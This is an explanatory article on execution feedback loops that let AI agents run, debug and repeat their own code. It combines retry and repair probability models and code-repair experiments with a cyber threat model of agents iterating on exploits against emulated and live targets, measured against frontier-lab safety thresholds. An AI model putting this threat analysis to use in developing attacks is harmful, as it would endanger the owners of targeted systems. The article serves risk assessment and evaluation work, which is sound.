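# Execution feedback loops that let AI agents debug and deploy their own outputs

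## What an execution feedback loop is, and the human work it replaces

An execution feedback loop is a cycle in which an AI system writes code, runs it, reads the result and revises the code. Programmers have always worked this way, because few programs of any size run correctly the first time. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could at first only write the code. A person had to copy it out, run it and report any error message back to the model. Developers have since connected models to tools that run code, so a model can now fix a broken program without a person running it and relaying the results.

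Execution feedback loops matter for misuse as well as convenience. Many assessments of what a malicious person could do with a language model assumed that the model might get a piece of hacking software mostly right, but that someone skilled would have to finish it. How far that assumption still holds depends on how well the loop works and whether anyone can interrupt it.

### The parts of the loop

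Every such loop combines a model, a place to run code, a signal of success or failure, and a rule for when to stop.

A language model only reads and writes text, in units called tokens that are often about as long as a short word. The software around it, called a scaffold (some developers say "harness"), passes the model's requests to tools and adds the results to the text the model reads next. The scaffold also supplies the instructions, a memory of earlier steps and any retries. An agent is a language model running inside a scaffold, able to take actions, see the results and continue. A trajectory is the full record of one agent's run on one task, and an artifact is anything the agent produces, such as a program or a short script.

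The agent usually runs its code in a sandbox, an isolated computer where mistakes do no damage. It can also use a real server, where running the code deploys it.

Execution feedback is the information that comes back from a run, such as an error message, a crash, a test result or a server's reply. It can hint at why an attempt failed (a diagnosis) or show whether it worked (a verdict). Anything that gives a verdict is a checker. A checker that is always right is an oracle, but most checkers are sometimes wrong.

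The simplest stopping rule is to stop when the output passes the check. Agents also need a rule for when it never passes, typically a cap on steps or tokens. Many scaffolds let the model decide when it has finished, which works only as well as the model can tell a finished artifact from an unfinished one.

### A worked example

Suppose a user wants a Python script that converts the dates in a spreadsheet into one standard format. The user supplies a test with three inputs, `2026-03-14`, `14 March 2026` and `14/03/2026`, and the script passes if it turns all three into the same date.

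On its first turn the model writes a function that expects year, month and day separated by hyphens. The scaffold runs the test. The first input goes through, and on the second Python halts with this message:

```
ValueError: time data '14 March 2026' does not match format '%Y-%m-%d'
```

The scaffold adds that line to the model's text. The line contains both the input that failed and the pattern that rejected it, so the cause of the failure is fairly clear. On the second turn, the model rewrites the function to try three patterns in order: the original, one with the month spelled out, and one with slashes and the month first. The scaffold runs the test again. Two inputs now pass, but the third fails because the last pattern reads 14 as the month. On the third turn, the model swaps the day and month in that pattern, all three inputs pass, and the agent stops.

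The agent used self-repair here, revising a failed attempt after seeing how it failed. The alternative is resampling, where the agent discards the failed script and writes a new one without looking at the error. Resampling might well have solved this task too, so a success after three tries does not by itself show that the feedback helped.

The choice of test dates also mattered, because an agent can repair only what the feedback exposes. If the slashed date had been `03/04/2026`, meaning 3 April, and the test had checked only that the script ran without an error, the month-first version would have read the date as 4 March and passed. The agent would then have stopped without fixing the bug.

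### What makes feedback good

Speed and cost limit how many attempts an agent can make. A thousand runs of a one-second test take about seventeen minutes, while a thousand runs of a three-day experiment, done in sequence, take more than eight years. Specific feedback makes each attempt more useful, because an error with a line number narrows the search more than a bare "failed" does. Feedback must also be accurate, because a false pass ends the loop too early and a false failure leads the agent to change code that already works. It should also be repeatable, because if the same program gives the same result every time, the agent can attribute a change in the result to the last change in the code.

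Software does well on all of these, though some bugs appear only under particular timing and some tests fail at random. Its main advantage is that the whole environment is also software, so a developer can restore it after a crash and run a hundred copies side by side.

A laboratory experiment has few of these properties. Cells take days to grow, materials cost money, and a contaminated sample can produce the same blank result as a mistaken design. Persuasion has different problems. Someone who doesn't reply gives almost no information, and someone who politely agrees may be giving false information. In either case the person remembers the first attempt, so a second attempt doesn't repeat the same test. Online campaigns produce data such as clicks quickly, but a click is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

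There is little direct evidence for this ranking. The most relevant comes from *More compute, more capability*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI varied inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task, and found that extra compute helped most where agents could check their own work, for instance by running code. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual compute budget. These results fit the argument, but AISI did not test laboratory work or persuasion, and it lists where and why extra compute helps as an open question.

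### The debugger in the threat model

Suppose a language model drafts an exploit, which is code or input that turns a software flaw into unauthorised access or control. The draft is nearly right, but it crashes the target program instead of taking control of it. A novice would be stuck at this point, while an expert could work out the cause but had less need of the draft in the first place. As long as outputs only partly worked, they helped experts more than novices, which limited the risk.

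An agent that can run the draft, see the crash and try again may get past that dead end without the expert. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, observes that the expertise and the availability of human operators both limit human-assisted attacks. Debugging takes up skilled operators' time, while an autonomous system could work on many targets at once, around the clock.

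A model needs more than a sandbox for this to work. The sandbox has to resemble the target environment closely enough that a fix that works in the sandbox also works in the target. The fault has to show up in the feedback, unlike the swapped month and day above. The model also has to be capable of making the repair, which has to be tested by experiment.

The same reasoning applies less easily to physical weapons, where the "run" is a laboratory procedure and official risk scales still account for a human interpreter. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, sorts model capabilities into tiers. Its lowest tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats includes general information that an expert must interpret before anyone can act on it. Examples for the next tier include information good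 enough to make troubleshooting succeed.

To do harm with a working exploit, somebody still has to deliver it, adjust it to the system it meets and respond when something goes wrong. An agent with deployment tools, such as a command line, network access or the ability to log in to other machines, may be able to do this work too, and by the same method, since a refused connection is also feedback. The feedback during deployment is usually worse, however. A live target, meaning a real system in use, may lock an intruder out after a few failures, and its defenders may notice. Attackers therefore benefit from debugging first on an emulated target, a copy of a system built for testing, where they can fail any number of times.

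People still choose the targets and start the agents, and evidence from misuse suggests that this work now matters more. Anthropic reviewed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it may miss the most careful actors.

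### Where safety frameworks draw the line

Leading AI developers publish frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, two kinds of threshold recur for cyber risk. Uplift thresholds are based on whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and autonomy thresholds are based on whether an AI system can carry out an attack from end to end without human intervention.

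The clearest autonomy threshold is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical level if, when equipped with tools, it can find zero-days (flaws the vendor does not yet know about) and develop working exploits for them, of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention". It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets when given only a broad goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The same phrase appears in the Critical threshold for biology, which covers a model that can complete the full engineering or synthesis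 cycle of a biological threat once somebody connects it to the right equipment.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) restates the cyber threshold and names Astra as the first model to meet it. It explains the threshold in plain words as finding and exploiting unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step". Read literally, that is looser than requiring no human intervention, since a person could step in occasionally without guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had said it would revise the framework, but it judged Astra by the 2025 wording.

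Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in force since 17 April, uses a different threshold. A model reaches the critical level for cyber if it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The threshold has no condition about human involvement. Feedback loops matter in testing, because under the framework evaluators should seek to apply appropriate scaffolding and inference-time compute. A model that fails when it answers once but succeeds when it can run and repair its code should therefore count as capable under either company's approach, provided that the evaluators build the loop.

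Thresholds of this sort change. In January 2026, the Forum's list still gave Meta's cyber threshold as the automated, end-to-end compromise of a well-protected corporate network. In April, Meta announced an updated framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. The new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses uplift to define its thresholds for weaponization, so the January wording may no longer describe Meta's position.

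### How researchers test agents

Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who do not, and they measure autonomy by giving an agent a task to do without human help. Most of the evidence about feedback loops comes from autonomy experiments. It is only indirect evidence about uplift, but it is relevant because a novice who can start a capable agent may need to do little else.

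The most common test of hacking ability is the capture-the-flag task, in which an agent must retrieve a hidden string. The string is close to an oracle, because an agent that produces it has almost certainly broken in, unless the solution leaked into its training data. A cyber range is a more elaborate test that simulates a network, where an agent can attempt an attack of many steps, moving from one machine to the next. The Forum points out that capture-the-flag tasks give the agent an explicit objective, which is rare in real conditions, and that ranges may have no defenders.

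To learn which parts of an agent make it succeed, researchers run ablations, experiments that remove one component, such as the error messages, and measure how much worse the agent does. They also have to set a token budget, the most text, in tokens, that the agent may read and write on one task. AISI has tested the same kinds of hacking task with budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. An agent can use its budget on one long attempt, which leaves room to find and fix mistakes, or on several short ones. The usual score for repeated attempts is pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k tries. It tends to rise with k even when the agent keeps nothing from earlier tries, so researchers have to compare any gain from feedback with what the extra tries would have achieved without it.

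## Theory: what retries, repair and checking add to a success rate

Suppose a model writes a working exploit one time in ten. If software tests each draft and prompts the model again after a failure, the success rate can rise far above 10% with no change to the model. Simple probability shows how far it can rise and what limits it.

### Independent retries

The simplest loop is resampling with an oracle. The agent makes an attempt, a perfect checker passes or fails it, and after a failure the agent starts again from nothing. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

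1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1, ten tries give a 65% chance of at least one success, 22 tries give 90% and 44 tries give 99%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked the formula in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using data on mathematics problems and on attempts to make chatbots break their own rules, and found that it held for each individual problem.

However, the tasks in a benchmark rarely share one value of p. Suppose that p is 0.2 on half of the tasks and zero on the other half. The average success rate on the first try is 10%. After ten tries the agent has solved 45% of the tasks, not the 65% that the formula gives for p = 0.1, and it can never pass 50%. Putting an average success rate into the formula always gives too high an answer when tasks differ in difficulty.

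*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment on retries, tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 reported problems from real software projects. Each project's own tests determined whether an attempt succeeded. Each attempt was a complete agent run in which the model could navigate and edit the code, without access to the other attempts. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each, and at least one of 250 attempts succeeded on 56%. With these repeated attempts, the weaker model outperformed the best system of the time, which solved 43% with a single attempt.

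Five attempts solved about 30% of the issues, and it took 250 to reach 56%. If every issue had had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, five attempts would have solved 58%. Schaeffer and colleagues explain slow gains of this sort by a tail of tasks on which p, the chance of success per attempt, is tiny. Each of those tasks is eventually solved, but the hardest need so many attempts that the average success rate rises slowly.

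### Rare success and no success

Retries can turn a very small chance of success per try, p, into a large overall success rate. If p is 0.001, at least one of 3,000 tries will succeed 95% of the time, but if p is zero, retries don't help. This difference matters a lot for misuse, and a short test can easily miss it. In 99% of ten-try tests, an agent with p = 0.001 will fail every try, just as an agent with p = 0 would.

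Ten straight failures are weak evidence, because at 95% confidence they are compatible with a success rate p as high as 26%. For longer runs of failures, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of attempts, so an evaluator needs about 3,000 straight failures to rule out a success rate above one in a thousand.

Brown and colleagues found examples of both situations. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Google's small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02% of problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. Eight models from another family, Pythia, solved none with 10,000 attempts per problem, perhaps because they had seen less code in training. Yet one of the smallest Pythia models went from 0.27% to 57% on mathematics problems with the same increase in attempts. A zero score may therefore reflect a skill the model lacks in one field, even if repeated attempts help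 it a great deal in another.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n tries per task generally do not determine the success rate for more than n tries, however many tasks the benchmark has. For example, an agent might have a 10% chance of success per try on every task in one benchmark, and in another a 20% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. One try per task cannot distinguish the two benchmarks, since the agent scores 10% on both. A second try can, because the agent would succeed twice on 1% of the tasks in the first benchmark and on 2% in the second.

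Singh and Singh then used Brown and colleagues' published data to calculate what an evaluator would know from 16 tries per task. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the failure rate after 1,000 tries was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 to more than 2,600. In the same data, Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed to solve 87 of 140 CodeContests problems in 10,000 tries each. Some of these may be beyond the model and others only very hard, but the counts alone don't show which.

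Tasks with p = 0 limit an attacker who needs to break into one particular system. They matter less to an attacker who will take any victim, because that attacker can move on to another target after a few dozen failures.

### Chains of steps

Most attacks take several steps, and the success rates multiply. If an agent succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes all ten steps of a ten-step attack with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. Now suppose the agent can see when a step has failed and try it again.

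| Retries allowed at each step | Success at one step | Success at all ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 11% |
| One | 96% | 66% |
| Two | 99.2% | 92% |
| Three | 99.84% | 98% |

With two retries allowed, a step takes 1.24 attempts on average, so the whole chain averages at most about 12.4 attempts, compared with ten for a flawless run. An agent that instead restarted the chain after each failure would need 23 full runs to reach the same 92%. The strongest theoretical reason to expect a lot from execution feedback is that it makes a moderately reliable model highly reliable for about a quarter more work.

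The calculation assumes that the agent notices each failure and that a failure doesn't undo earlier progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out how much the second assumption matters. By its formulas, an agent facing ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, needs an average of 12.5 step attempts if it keeps its progress and about 42 if every failure sends it back to the start. The gap is much larger for a weak agent. With four steps, a one-in-a-thousand chance of success at each, and 100 step attempts in total, the agent's probability of finishing is about four in a million if it keeps its progress and about one in ten billion if it doesn't.

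Safety testers often test an agent on each step of a dangerous task separately, because complete successes are too rare to measure. Suppose an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four steps, and the testers want to be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of completing all four steps during a campaign of repeated attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that these results are enough for a campaign of up to 169 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

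A fixed failure rate per step also implies that the success rate falls exponentially with task length. Toby Ord proposed this as a description of AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The tasks an agent completes 80% of the time would then be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate drops as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual curves of success against task length cannot establish this, because a mix of easier and harder tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) supports a constant failure rate more directly. It varied task length and found that an exponential decline fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, some strong models stayed nearly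 perfect up to a certain length and then dropped sharply.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the most extreme demonstration of checking at every step. In the experiment, GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. Without checking, a model that errs once in a thousand moves has practically no chance of finishing. The experimenters gave each move to a separate model call and kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. By their formula, this reduces an error rate of one in a thousand moves to about one in a billion, which gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run.

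Voting replaced a test here, and it works only where the most common answer is right. The prompt also contained the strategy, so the model only had to follow it. When every move had its own check, total cost grew only slightly faster than the number of moves, but it grew exponentially with the number of moves between checks. This cost result probably carries over better to other tasks.

### Repair

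Two numbers describe a round of self-repair. Let r be the chance that the round turns a wrong answer into a right one, and c the chance that a right answer is still right afterwards. If a share a of the answers is right before the round, the share afterwards is

c × a + r × (1 − a)

In the long run the share stops changing, so a = ca + r(1 − a). Collecting the terms in a gives a(1 − c + r) = r, and therefore

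a = r / (1 − c + r)

With r = 0.2 and c = 0.95, the long-run rate is 0.2 / 0.25, or 80%. At that point, out of every 100 answers, the agent spoils 5% of the 80 right ones and fixes 20% of the 20 wrong ones, so four answers change in each direction. The rate approaches 80% whether the agent starts with 10% right or 95%.

With a reliable executed test, the agent stops when its program passes, so it never breaks a working program by editing it, and c becomes 1. The formula then gives r / r, or 100%, as long as r is above zero on every task. The table compares repair without the test, repair with it, and resampling with it, all starting from a 10% success rate.

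| Rounds after the first attempt | Repair, r = 0.2, c = 0.95 | Repair, r = 0.2, c = 1 | Resampling, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% | 19% |
| 5 | 63% | 71% | 47% |
| 10 | 76% | 90% | 69% |
| No limit | 80% | 100% | 100% |

When c = 1, repair follows the same formula as resampling, with r in place of p after the first attempt. Repair therefore beats resampling only if r exceeds p by enough to justify the extra text the model has to read. The verdict from execution feedback raises c, which helps resampling as much as repair, while the diagnosis can raise r, which helps only repair. But r may also be lower than p if the failed draft steers the model back towards the same mistake. Only measured repair rates can show which is higher.

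Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive the same equation in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and test it on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated the two probabilities from a single round of correction and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results. Llama3-8B-Instruct reached the same final accuracy wherever they set its initial accuracy between 0% and 100%. When they simulated an oracle by stopping at the first right answer, accuracy rose towards 100%.

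In these experiments the models received the question again, with no test results or error messages. The fit is good evidence for the form of the equation, but it doesn't show what r would be for an agent that can read a crash report.

### Faulty checkers

The results so far assume a checker that is never wrong. Suppose instead that it accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones, and that p = 0.1. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 are right and pass, and 45 of the 900 wrong ones also pass. So 100 of the 145 accepted answers, or 69%, are right. More retries make the agent more likely to get an answer accepted, but the share of accepted answers that are right stays at 69%.

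Accepting wrong answers does the most harm when the model is weak. With the same checker, 95% of accepted answers are right when p = 0.5, but only 17% when p = 0.01. If the checker accepts just 1% of wrong answers, the figure for p = 0.1 rises from 69% to 92%. Rejecting right answers does less harm because it mainly makes the agent retry more often.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in practice. They let models resample on two sets of simple programming problems until the code passed the standard tests, then ran much more thorough tests on the code that passed. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the thorough ones. For several of these models, the ceiling was so low that even unlimited tries could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

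Differences in task difficulty make later answers even less reliable, because easy tasks tend to pass early and leave mostly hard ones to retry. Stroebl and colleagues model this with values based on Llama 3.1 8B. Each try has an 87% chance of being right on the 58% of tasks that are easy and a 13% chance on the rest, and the tests accept a quarter of wrong answers. These values imply that 84% of the answers accepted on the first try are right. After one rejection, 83% of the remaining tasks are hard, and only 58% of the answers accepted on the second try are right. On the third try, the figure is 42%. In their experiments, when a wrong answer did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best policy was to stop after five tries or fewer, even if computation was free.

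Without a usable checker, retries add almost nothing to the success rate, because the right answer still has to be picked out from the wrong ones. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems in 100 tries, and to 98.44% in 10,000. But when they selected answers by majority voting or with a second model that scored them, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range.

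Success is easier to check in hacking than in most programming, because the final goal often comes with a nearly perfect test, such as whether the agent found the hidden string in a capture-the-flag task. Intermediate steps are harder to judge. A crash, for instance, may or may not mean that an attacker could take control of the program.

### What a success costs

If one attempt costs C and succeeds with probability p, an agent needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed, at an expected cost of C/p. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El et al., 2025) uses this ratio to compare models with one another and with human experts. The expected cost is finite if success is merely rare, but infinite if p = 0.

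Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that an agent's attempt costs $2, and that a skilled person charges $100 an hour and needs two hours to fix a broken draft, for a total of $200. At p = 0.1, the agent costs $20 per success, a tenth as much as the person. The costs are equal at p = 0.01, and at p = 0.001 the agent costs $2,000 per success. At these assumed prices, an agent that fails 98 times in 100 is still cheaper than the person, provided a reliable test can identify the successes.

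An attacker doesn't know p in advance, and some tasks will be impossible. In the earlier mixture, half of the tasks have p = 0.2 and half have p = 0. If the agent gives up after ten tries, it makes 7.2 attempts per task on average, solves 45% of the tasks, and spends about $32 per success. That is more than the $20 calculated from the average success rate, but far below $200.

In at least one case, running a cheap model several times solved more issues for less money than running an expensive model once. On SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues paid $0.0072 per attempt for DeepSeek's model and $0.13 for GPT-4o. Five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, or about 12 cents per solved issue. One GPT-4o attempt per issue solved 24% for $39, or about 54 cents per solved issue. The prices date from 2024, but the comparison doesn't depend on their absolute level.

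Running attempts in parallel can also lower the cost per success, if successes tend to come early. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, gives a hypothetical example in which an attempt succeeds after $1 with probability 0.8, succeeds after $100 with probability 0.1, and otherwise fails after $100. The average cost per success, including money spent on failures, is about $23. Running two attempts in parallel and stopping both when one succeeds raises the success rate from 90% to 99% and lowers the cost per success to about $10, because one attempt usually succeeds quickly and the other is stopped before it becomes expensive.

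Erol and colleagues found that extra computation spent on voting or self-refinement, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, rarely justified its cost on question-answering and mathematics tasks. Neither method checked answers by running a test, so the result is weak evidence about debugging.

### Assumptions that real tasks break

Failures are often correlated. If an agent has misunderstood a program, ten fresh attempts may contain the same misunderstanding. In the extreme case, where one hidden factor decides every attempt at a task, the chance that at least one of ten tries at p = 0.1 succeeds is 10%, compared with 65% if the tries were independent. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of repeated agent runs collected by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. In 83% of cases, all runs of a task had the same outcome, against about 60% if the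 runs had been independent. The cause could be shared errors or differences in difficulty that the analysis didn't capture. Either would make retries less useful than an average success rate suggests.

In a chain of steps, correlation instead raises the success rate. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success at each of ten steps. If one hidden factor, such as whether the agent has understood the network, decides the outcome of all ten, the agent completes the chain 80% of the time, rather than the 11% expected if the steps were independent. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that this can invalidate a safety estimate built from separate tests of each step, because steps that look unlikely and independent may succeed together. Assuming independence therefore overstates how much an attacker gains from retries and understates the attacker's chance of completing a chain.

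Retries help less when the agent misses some of its failures. Suppose the agent in the ten-step chain notices only half of them and treats the rest as successes. One retry per step then gives a success rate of 28% instead of 66%, and even unlimited retries give only 31%. Meyerson and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in their puzzle. The first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. They reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted, which turned out to be signs of confused reasoning.

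A failed attempt can change a live target, for instance by locking the attacker out. If each failure has probability q of permanently ending the attack, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding, even with unlimited attempts, is p / (p + (1 − p)q). With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, that is 36%. On an emulated target q is zero, so the chance rises to 100%. The attacker still has to make the last attempt on the live system, but by then p may be much higher.

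## Experiments on code repair: does feedback add more than extra attempts?

Theory doesn't settle whether a model is more likely to succeed by repairing a failed program or by writing a new one. Researchers have been measuring this since 2023, mostly on short Python problems, and their results conflict.

### A fair comparison

Many claims that self-repair helps are based on comparing a model that can revise its program with the same model given only one attempt. Any gains from the extra attempts are then wrongly attributed to feedback.

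*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to compare repair only with a model's first attempt. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) solved 56.6% of a set of basic Python problems on its first attempt. After up to eight rounds of repair using test results, it had solved 68.8%, so feedback seemed to add about 12 percentage points. But the same model solved 74.9% when given up to eight fresh attempts instead.

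The two methods should also use the same amount of compute. Some researchers let each method generate the same number of programs, but giving each the same number of tokens is the stricter test because each repair involves extra text.

### Early results

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repairing failed programs with making extra attempts, allowing each method the same total number of programs. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama, a smaller open model from Meta. In the repair method, the model wrote one or more programs, and software ran them against the task's tests. For each failure, the model received the error message, explained the fault in a few sentences and wrote a repaired program. The tasks came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and APPS, a harder collection of interview and competition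 problems.

Repair often failed to beat resampling, especially on small budgets. On APPS, GPT-4's success rate was at most 8% higher in relative terms with repair than with resampling, and GPT-3.5 gained very little. The split of the budget between drafts and repairs mattered more. GPT-4's success rate on APPS with ten drafts and one repair of each was 1.05 times its rate with 20 drafts and no repairs, but with two drafts and ten repairs of each, it was 0.97 times its rate with 22 drafts and no repairs. This is probably because some drafts are nearly right and others are hopeless, so a wider variety of drafts makes it more likely that at least one is worth repairing.

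The study also found that a model's repairs and its fresh attempts tend to succeed on the same problems. Both have high success rates on easy problems and low rates on hard ones, so it is difficult to predict which method will do better on a given task.

Better explanations of the bugs made GPT-4's repairs much more likely to pass. Olausson and colleagues recruited 16 people to explain what was wrong with 40 failing programs that GPT-4 had written, then had GPT-4 attempt repairs from those explanations. The share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3% with GPT-4's own explanations to 52.6% with the human ones. On competition problems, the hardest group, it rose from 3.7% to 14.7%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, and the human ones in 7 of 80. In 2023, the skilled debugger in the threat model could therefore still contribute a lot, even when the model could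 see the error message.

### Two studies from 2026

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) tested seven newer models on HumanEval, with a first attempt and up to four repairs. All seven improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points. For four of them, Arimbur also measured how well five independent samples would do.

| Model | Solved with repair | Solved with resampling | Tokens saved by repair |
|---|---|---|---|
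| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 11% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 39% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 52% |

Repair matched or beat resampling for three of the four models and used fewer tokens for all four. But the two methods differed in temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Arimbur ran repair at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, and resampling at 0.8. Resampling needs some randomness, since otherwise every attempt would be the same, but repair could have used 0.8 too. Arimbur acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the error messages from the effect of temperature.

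The margins are narrow too. Llama 3.3 70B's lead with repair is four problems. In a separate experiment on the wording of the repair prompt, the same model's first-attempt score varied by five problems between runs, although the setup for the first attempt had not changed.

The token savings probably come more from when each method stopped than from feedback. The repair method stopped as soon as a program passed, so Llama 3.3 70B made 236 attempts, at about 475 tokens each. Arimbur's token counts suggest that resampling drew all five samples for every problem, or 820 attempts at about 280 tokens each. If resampling had also stopped at the first pass, it would probably have used fewer tokens than repair.

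Verma tested smaller models but kept the temperature at 0.8 for every retry and added a placebo condition. After a failure, the model got up to eight retries under one of four conditions. In the first, it received only the original task again. In the placebo condition, it also saw its failed program and a notice that the program was wrong. In the feedback condition, it saw the failed program, an input that failed, the expected output and the actual output. The last condition added an instruction to diagnose the fault in writing before fixing it. The problems came from MBPP+, a set of 378 basic Python tasks with extra tests.

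| Model size | First attempt | Fresh attempts | Placebo | Feedback | Feedback and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Real feedback did not measurably beat the placebo at any model size. The largest difference, 2.6 points for the middle model, could easily be due to chance. Seeing the failed program hurt the two smaller models, which scored 6.1 and 6.9 points lower with the placebo than with fresh attempts. For the largest model, this gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

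Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, where a model shown its failed program tends to make small edits to it instead of trying another approach. Between 33% and 68% of such retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Prompt length alone does not explain the harm, because lengthening the prompt with correct solutions to other problems made no measurable difference.

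*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) gave an early hint of this when it tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, on a similar set of problems. According to *Dr. Boot* (2025), Codex went from 61.4% to 68.2% when the only feedback was that its program was wrong, and to 69.4% when it also saw the test output. So 6.8 of the 8 points gained came without any detail about the error.

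A second placebo experiment had partly different results. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, took 290 cases in which a model of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters had failed a problem eight times, and gave the model four more attempts at each. The model solved 26 with fresh attempts, 8 when shown its failed program, 11 when generic remarks were added to the failed program as a placebo, and 26 when facts from the test run were added instead. The facts helped more than the placebo, but only enough to offset the harm from showing the failed program. That advantage over the placebo is fragile, because it reversed in a small separate sample.

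### Does model size explain the disagreement?

Larger models generally handled repair better. Repair did worse than resampling for Arimbur's smallest model but better for the largest, and in Verma's experiment the harm from seeing a failed program had almost disappeared at 7 billion parameters.

Verma's data suggest that a model's ability matters more than its size. In a repeat of the experiment on DeepSeek-Coder, a family of models from another developer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did about as well on its first attempts as the 3-billion-parameter model in the table. The placebo lowered its score by 4.5 points, fairly close to the other model's 6.9. A much weaker DeepSeek model, which solved only 20% of problems on its first attempt, lost 13.8 points. Across six combinations of model and numerical precision, the correlation between first-attempt success and the size of the loss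 was 0.96 (better models lost less). This is consistent with anchoring, since a better model's failed program is a better starting point, but six data points are too few to establish a general rule.

Model ability explains why the harm fades, but not why feedback would start to help. The difference between feedback and placebo stayed near zero at every model size Verma tested. Arimbur's experiment had no placebo, so Llama 3.3 70B's small lead could come from the error messages, the temperature or chance. Settling the question would require running Verma's four conditions on a large model.

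The content of the feedback probably matters as well. In Arimbur's experiment on HumanEval, the models fixed about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, where the message gives the name, but only about 45% of failures in which the program ran and gave a wrong answer. Models also did better when the prompt asked them to reason step by step about the error before fixing it. For Llama 3.3 70B, this raised the gain from two rounds of repair by 5.5 points, compared with a prompt that gave the error and asked for a fix.

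*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) reports a much larger effect. In its controlled study, coding agents repaired code that broke a project's architecture rules, with or without findings from an external checker that located each violation. Agents without the findings had to infer the rules from the code. The findings raised the repair rate by 43 to 48 percentage points when repairs also had to compile to count. The comparison has no placebo and concerns design rules, not crashes or failed tests. Still, it suggests that feedback helps most when it contains information the model could not work out from the task itself.

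### Telling stronger agents whether they succeeded

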